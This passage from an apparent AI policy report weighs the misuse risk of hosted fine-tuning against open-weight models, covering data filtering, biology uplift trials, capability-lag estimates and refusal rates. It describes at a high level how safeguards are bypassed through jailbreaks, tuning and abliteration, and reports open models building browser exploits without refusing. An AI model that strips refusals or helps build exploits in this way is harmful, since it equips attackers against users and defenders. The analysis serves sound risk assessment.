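Refusals hide knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning it by removing dangerous material from the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. If fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, open-weight models filtered this way would be weaker substitutes for closed ones. In the marginal risk formula, $p_b$ would fall, and hosted tuning of an unfiltered closed model would add more risk. Safer open-weight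 models could therefore strengthen the case for restricting hosted tuning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, gave the most encouraging early evidence. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter took out 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests, but on questions about biology relevant to weapons they did much worse, and in one format they did no better than guessing. (The questions themselves were harmless.)

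The team then tried to restore the knowledge by tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens (word fragments), whereas defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

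Ten thousand steps is less protection than it sounds because, as O'Brien and colleagues themselves noted, anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, estimated that the computing needed to reverse the filter would now cost less than $100. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that an attacker who has the weights chooses the data, the training method and the number of updates. A defence has to leave that attacker with a model that either won't comply with harmful requests or is no longer generally useful.

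Finding the right text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has the text. O'Brien and colleagues used more than 24,000 documents from a research project whose datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make, and they expected actually dangerous material to be harder to assemble. If so, filtering should work best against novices. A group with enough expertise to collect and check the material can probably restore the model's knowledge, but it also needs the model's help less.

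An attacker can also avoid retraining by putting a relevant document in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The model may save an attacker a lot of work in understanding and applying the document, although anyone who can find it could also read it without a model.

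OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets when training gpt-oss, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without that reduction. Halving the text on a subject is a much weaker measure than trying to remove all of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also suggests that implementation details may explain why filtering worked in one case and not the other, though developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

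In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the pretraining data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered data needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to match the word-filtered model in medicine, and about one-thirtieth to match the document-filtered one. Undoing the word filtering took 13 times as much medical text as undoing a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining.

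In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second measure to document filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. For a model with about one billion weights, restoring its performance on medical papers took 2.09 million tokens of tuning, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. On medical questions, the model's advantage over one with word-level filtering disappeared when they continued tuning well past that point.

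Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, smaller, specialised models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Removing virus proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave but had little effect on predictions for other proteins. Tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost under $80 even for the largest model. Most of the sequences are public, so the difficulty of finding data offers little protection in this field.

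It is not yet clear whether filtering will become more durable as models grow. In the protein study, reversing it took more resources in larger models. The extra resistance in *DETER* also rose with size, from 3 times that of filtering alone in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less tuning to undo filtering, relative to their original training, and in *DETER* the number of tokens needed to undo ordinary document filtering fell slightly with size. All these models are tiny compared with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than a hundred billion weights, and even smaller compared with frontier models.

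*Open Technical Problems* notes that filtering seems to work for knowledge of a whole scientific field but not for simpler tendencies such as writing abusive text, and that nobody knows how well it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. For now, filtering seems more likely to make open-weight models a weaker substitute for closed ones in biology than in cybersecurity.

A closed developer can also filter its training data. A customer who removed the refusals from such a model would find less dangerous knowledge in it and would have to upload what was missing. The text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models would fill roughly 600 MB, more than Microsoft accepts in a single file. A host is also much more likely to notice thousands of papers on dangerous viruses than ten innocent-looking examples. Filtering should therefore protect a hosted model better than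 a downloaded one, even if the weights are identical.

### From test scores to laboratory results

A model's high score on a biology test doesn't mean a novice using it can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half, chosen at random, could use AI models. These were the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

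Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62, which would mean it more than doubled people's chances.

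Novices gained far more on biology problems they could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised their accuracy on such problems from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, which a beginner may not recognise as mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

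The trial suggests that removing a safeguard can matter less than test scores imply. With the classifiers off, participants faced fewer barriers than ordinary customers, and most still failed. In the formula for the gain from tuning, $s$ was apparently not much higher than $s_0$, which limits the value of removing refusals. But nobody had fine-tuned the models to be better at laboratory work, so the trial provides no evidence about skill training. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as a worst case, since models and people's skill at using them were both improving. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and a trained biologist might benefit more from them than a beginner.

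The trial was also too small to answer its question reliably. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Comparing a tuned closed model with a tuned open-weight one would be harder still, because both groups would have AI and the difference between them would probably be smaller. A trial with conventional statistical standards would need nearly 600 people in each group to distinguish the 5% and 2% chances in the earlier worked example of marginal risk.

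Developers will therefore mostly have to estimate $p_c$ and $p_b$ from test scores and expert judgement, as Murray and colleagues do. Experts predicted badly here. In a survey taken before the results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the people without AI and 27% of those with it would complete the central tasks.

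## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If developers have to estimate $p_c$ and $p_b$ mostly from test scores, they need to know how far apart closed and open-weight models score. Published estimates of the capability gap range from about two to eight months, and those for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone cover that whole range. Testers use different tests and rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Most of them compare open-weight models with the best closed models, but the closed models that customers can tune are mostly older and weaker.

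### Counting the days

The usual measure is a lag in time. Take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days since that model came out. In symbols, the lag on day $t$ is

$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : C(s) \ge O(t)\}$$

Here $O(t)$ is the best score of any open-weight model available on day $t$, and $C(s)$ is the best score of any closed model available on day $s$.

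Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models released at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scores 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. The lag was therefore 64 days on that date. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

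A model's lag is therefore smallest on the day its weights come out. The lag then grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026 and is the best American open-weight model on this index. The average lag over all the days between releases would be longer.

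The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot AI announced its model in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* on 23 October, when customers could already use it on Moonshot's servers, and promised the weights by 4 November. The lag is 52 days counting to the announcement and 64 days counting to 4 November. The 64-day figure better reflects how long a misuser would have had to wait for an alternative to a hosted service, because nobody could tune the model privately until the weights were out.

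A lag in days also doesn't reflect closed models released after the matching one. Later in November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368 on the same index. This left Kimi 31 points behind the frontier, but on the release date its lag grew by one day, as usual. The score gap, $C(t) - O(t)$, does increase after such a release, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what models at each score can do.

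The lag between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The measured lag shows how long defenders had to prepare for capabilities that open models have just reached, but not how long they have for the newest capabilities.

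### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Using this index, it estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model at the time.

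In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, and put the score gap at 8 ECI points. Its earlier estimate was three months, but the rise is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and Epoch had switched from averaging over levels of the index to averaging over days.

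The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a longer lag. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. It gave models nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. This treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

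$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Because it estimates how hard each task is, CAISI can put models on one scale even if they did not all attempt the same tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out close to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025.

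Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had released on 16 June. The model was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

Several other estimates cover cybersecurity alone. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, after measuring six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built from cyber tests. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, scored highest among open-weight models on that index.

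| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
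| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

These figures don't form a trend. UK AISI found the cyber gap narrowing over a period in which Epoch found the general gap slightly wider, and no two rows use exactly the same method.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how to count ties. All scores are somewhat uncertain, so a tester has to decide how close an open model must come to count as having caught up. For its May estimate, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index each time. If the open model beat the older closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from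 four months to six.

Six months seems the better figure for calculating marginal risk. Under the 5% rule, an open model can count as matching a closed one even when it is very probably worse, but a developer estimating $p_b$ needs the most likely value. The index's usual rate of growth also supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months.

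The treatment of ties also explains why Raschka and Epoch AI disagree about Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024, while Epoch AI puts it level. It scored 128.1 on the ECI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, scored 130.0, a difference Epoch AI treated as noise.

Private tests give longer lags than public ones. A developer can train on a published benchmark, deliberately or by accident, or adjust a model until its score improves. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's evaluation included two benchmarks with private questions, and V4 Pro did much worse on those. On a public competition mathematics benchmark, it scored 97%, against 100% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another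 programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The eight-month estimate therefore deserves more weight than the two-month one. It may also be more accurate than Epoch AI's averages, since Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

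The gap is also wider on longer tasks, at least in cybersecurity. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner exercises to expert problems. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. UK AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

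DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. It matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier for cybersecurity even then. UK AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they handled long plans badly. In OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, poor management of long tasks was a bigger problem than missing knowledge.

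Testers can also underestimate a model if they do too little elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance through methods such as better prompts, better tools and more attempts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI says that its light elicitation probably made open models look slightly weaker than they are. None of the testers fine-tuned the models first, although a misuser would. The marginal risk formula uses the gap between a tuned closed model and a tuned open one, and these estimates are only a proxy for that gap.

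Some of the difference comes from the date from which testers measure the lag. Reporting Barry's result in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the best open-weight model as about level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. If they counted back from October, GLM-5.3 trailed by closer to four or five months when it launched in August. That fits better with a comparison written for Anthropic at the end of September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier.

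Most estimates leave out closed models that developers have not released to the public, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI lists this as another reason its estimate of the lag may be too short. This omission could matter a great deal for national security. It matters less for hosted fine-tuning, because people who would misuse an unreleased model can't reach it with or without a tuning service. It would matter more if a developer planned to offer tuning of such a model.

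### A few months can be a large difference in score

The abilities of closed models can change a lot during a four-month lag. One example comes from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score depends on how many milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

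CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be about four months behind those of closed models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5, which came out less than two months before it, and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

The difference was even larger in July, when Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

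A misuser who needs full control of a computer may get little from an attack that only crashes a browser. If that misuser relies on the model alone, $p_b$ with Kimi K3 could be close to zero, no matter how many months it trails closed models. A skilled attacker might be able to turn the crash into full control, so the difference between the two matters most for people who can't.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. That difference may matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Repeated attempts also cost less with open models. UK AISI estimated that a full run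 costs about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the simulated network has no defenders, and a real security team might well notice the first few failures.

Both institutes tested closed models with the safeguards around them, such as classifiers, switched off. That is sensible for measuring ability, but a customer would face those safeguards, and a host can keep them running on a tuned model too. For someone trying to misuse a model, closed models' lead over open-weight ones should therefore be smaller than it is in these scores.

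The score gap can also shrink fast. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, more than double GLM-5.2's score two months earlier and not far below the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because the 54.4% comes from the developer, Z.ai, and CAISI ran its own version of the test. But Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also found GLM-5.3 strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic has reasons to stress the danger, since it competes with Z.ai and favours tighter safeguards, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

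By then, closed models had improved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. The two models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An open-weight model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level would presumably fail too, even if a comparison of release dates put it only a few months behind. UK AISI has so far reported results on this network only for OpenAI's models.

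General indexes show similar jumps. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a separate scale from the one Raschka used, when it appeared on 23 October. That put it above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both on 53, and three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If both figures come from the same version of the index, the gap roughly quadrupled in six weeks.

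The ECI makes it possible to convert such a jump into months. Mantell and Stewart score Fable 5.1 at 166, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November, score Fable 5.2 at 174. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so an 8-point gain would normally take nearly seven months, but Anthropic's models made it in about ten weeks. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI, as it does on Raschka's index, it is three months behind by the calendar and about seven months behind at the usual rate of progress. The seven-month figure is probably the better guide to how much more a misuser could do with the closed model.

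### Which closed models can customers tune?

Comparing open-weight models with Fable 5.2 shows how much risk a host would add by offering tuning of a frontier model, which hosts mostly don't do. Comparing open-weight models with the closed models that customers can already tune shows how much risk existing tuning services add, and how much a developer would remove by closing one.

Epoch AI's ECI scores from May 2026 cover several of these models. The best open-weight model in that estimate was Kimi K2.6, from April.

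| Model | Who can tune it in late 2026 | ECI score, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Microsoft's customers and OpenAI's remaining ones | 137.6 |
| o4-mini | Microsoft's customers and OpenAI's remaining ones | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft's customers, by invitation | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | Anyone with suitable hardware | 151.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google's customers | 156.3 |

Kimi K2.6 was clearly ahead of GPT-4.1, but its leads over o4-mini and GPT-5 were within the margin of error. By 28 May 2025, six weeks after GPT-4.1 came out, DeepSeek had published an open-weight model that passed it with a score of 142.2. Open-weight models had passed o4-mini by January 2026, when Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. In these cases the open-weight model is now the more capable one.

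Claude 3 Haiku, the only Anthropic model that can be tuned on Amazon's Bedrock service, is much further behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI gave it a score of 118.0, slightly lower than that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

Google is the exception. Open-weight models have probably passed Gemini 3.5 Flash since May, when it outscored all of them and led Kimi K2.6 by nearly five points, although the error ranges overlap. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1, it should score about 166. Subtracting Epoch's average gap of 8 points from Fable 5.2's 174 gives the same number. Even CAISI's more pessimistic estimate of an eight-month lag would put today's best open-weight model at about 158 points, where the closed frontier was in early April 2026 and still slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash.

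Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google opened to supervised tuning on 20 November, may be close to the best open-weight models or ahead of them. Google released it at most six months after Gemini 3.5 Flash. If it improved on that model at the frontier's usual rate, it would have gained up to seven points and would score up to 163, though this is a guess. Of the closed models open to general tuning, it seems the most likely to give someone who wants to misuse it help that they couldn't get from an open-weight model.

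These scores measure general ability, and the order could differ for a particular harm. For example, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The model therefore probably trails closed models by longer in hacking than in general ability, unless fine-tuning can restore what Moonshot removed. Someone who wants to misuse a model for hacking could choose GLM-5.3 instead. Its predecessor matched closed models from February 2026 on UK AISI's short tasks, and those models are newer than GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5.

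So for most of the closed models that customers can tune today, $p_c$ is probably no higher than $p_b$, at least for a misuser with the means to tune the best open-weight models. Closing the fine-tuning services for these models would remove little risk. Keeping frontier models out of such services may remove much more, because those models still have a substantial lead over open-weight ones.

Hardware limits who can run or tune the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, has 2.8 trillion weights. Storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of the best gaming graphics card, and training takes even more. Someone who can't rent or borrow a large cluster has to use a smaller open-weight model, while a customer of a hosted service needs only an account.

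Even so, small open-weight models are not very far behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). If that still holds, a model that runs on a home computer today should be about as capable as the best closed model of December 2025, which scored roughly 153 on the ECI. That is above GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5, but below Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's tuning service may therefore offer a real improvement to a misuser with only a home computer, but the older OpenAI models probably don't.

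## What an excluded user can do with open-weight models

To replace the hosted model, a user turned away by a host must get an open-weight model running, overcome its refusals and, for some purposes, tune it. If this takes so much money or skill that most people give up, refusing to host tuning prevents more harm than the capability gap suggests, but if it takes only an afternoon, refusing does little more than delay misuse. For misuse that doesn't require tuning, the effort seems closer to an afternoon.

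### Getting a model to run

The cheapest way to run a model privately is to pick one that fits on a gaming computer. Epoch AI found that such models match the frontier within a year, assuming a single top graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 in 2025. A copy of Epoch AI's page on the Longterm Wiki gives the lag as 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI added that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open-weight models for particular benchmarks.

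A lag of that length can mean a much weaker model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model only three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September 2026. But the best one that could run on a single server was ten points below the top, and the best one that could run on a single graphics processor was 23 points below. A model that runs on a home computer is probably good enough to write phishing emails, but it is a poor substitute for a frontier model in attacking a well-defended network.

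The best open-weight models need data-centre hardware. GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3 share a base model of about 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Kimi K3 is four times as large. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up about 700 gigabytes. CAISI ran it in this form on rented processors, including Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about five H200s. Cloud companies rent out this hardware by the hour. Someone who already manages servers could probably have GLM-5.2 running within a day, but a beginner might take much longer.

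A user who doesn't mind a provider being able to read their prompts can use an open-weight model without their own hardware. Companies other than the developer can run the model and sell access to it, so using GLM-5.3 can be as simple as opening an account. The host of a closed model can read prompts too, but a user who loses an account with one provider of an open-weight model can try another that offers the same model.

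Price is not much of an obstacle either. UK AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, versus $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, versus $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so someone running the weights on rented machines might pay more, especially if the machines sit idle between tasks.

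Legitimate developers often have trouble with open-weight models. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published with the research company SlashData, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge, 23% named complex deployment and 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning. Only 12% had no major challenges. Open-weight models also ended up in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

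It is unclear how far these figures apply to misusers. A company has to keep its product running for thousands of customers, while a criminal may need the model to work only a handful of times. A criminal also won't worry much about compliance rules, which 26% of the developers listed as a concern along with security and privacy. But the survey respondents are software developers, and a misuser without that background would find the technical steps harder.

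### How much open-weight models refuse

A misuser who gets GLM-5.2 running may find that it already does what they wanted to tune it to do. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Even the most effective one didn't change the result much, and the jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

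CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten of ExploitBench's attack-building tasks, with up to 300 turns on each, and it never refused. None of the tasks stated a harmful purpose, so the model's refusals apparently depend much more on stated intent, which a misuser can leave out, than on the work itself.

In the earlier formula for the gain from tuning, $q$ was a misuser's chance of getting an untuned model to help. For building attacks with GLM-5.2, $q$ seems close to 1, in which case removing refusals would add almost nothing. A closed model with strong safeguards has a much lower $q$. Someone might therefore want to remove a closed model's refusals through hosted tuning and, if the host won't allow it, use an open-weight model that rarely refuses even without tuning.

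GLM-5.2 was more cautious in biology. It answered fewer of CAISI's sensitive questions than other Chinese models, but it answered more of them than the American models, and in greater detail. CAISI graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could waste a novice's time.

The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but it complied after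 the testers asked again a few times.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but the result fits what CAISI and UK AISI saw in other open-weight models.

All these tests relied on prompts, which is why CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2. Anyone with the weights can also remove refusals directly. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Once one person has done this and shared the edited copy, others can download it without knowing how to tune a model.

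### What GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's security fixes

A model that never refuses is of little use to a misuser if it can't do the work. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Mozilla's Firefox browser. When programmers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, they often publish the fixed code before users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw, though this has traditionally taken a lot of expertise.

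The Epoch AI team gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to produce an attack on each version of Firefox, with only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page in one of those versions would have exposed the files on their computer, without clicking on anything. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The team used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, and neither the model nor any provider stopped them.

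The $1,000 figure makes the attack look easier than it was. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of that because they wouldn't need to keep their experiments offline, but they would still have to learn how to direct the model. The team tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they were researchers who knew which kind of attack to aim for, and a real novice might not.

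Ament and colleagues also failed to break into Google's Chrome browser after spending about the same amount again. They warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. Based on early test results, they thought Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, which should make such attacks harder.

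Closed models could do similar work earlier. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that the company's public models could also build some when it switched off their safeguards. This result isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch AI counted whole releases, each of which may give the attacker several flaws to choose from.

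A ban on tuning closed models would not have prevented the Firefox attacks, because they required neither a closed model nor tuning. Restriction could help more with Chrome. If a tuned frontier model could break into Chrome and GLM-5.3 could not, hosted tuning would give a misuser a capability that the open-weight model lacks.

GLM-5.3 can't reliably carry out some other attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. An attacker who knows how to take over when the model gets stuck could do better than these results suggest.

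### When a misuser still needs to tune

Some misusers want a model to do something that no prompt can make it do. They may need knowledge that the developer filtered out or a skill that the model never learned. Some open-weight developers have begun training hacking skills into their models themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A private user would struggle to match that training, but anyone who downloads the model benefits from it.

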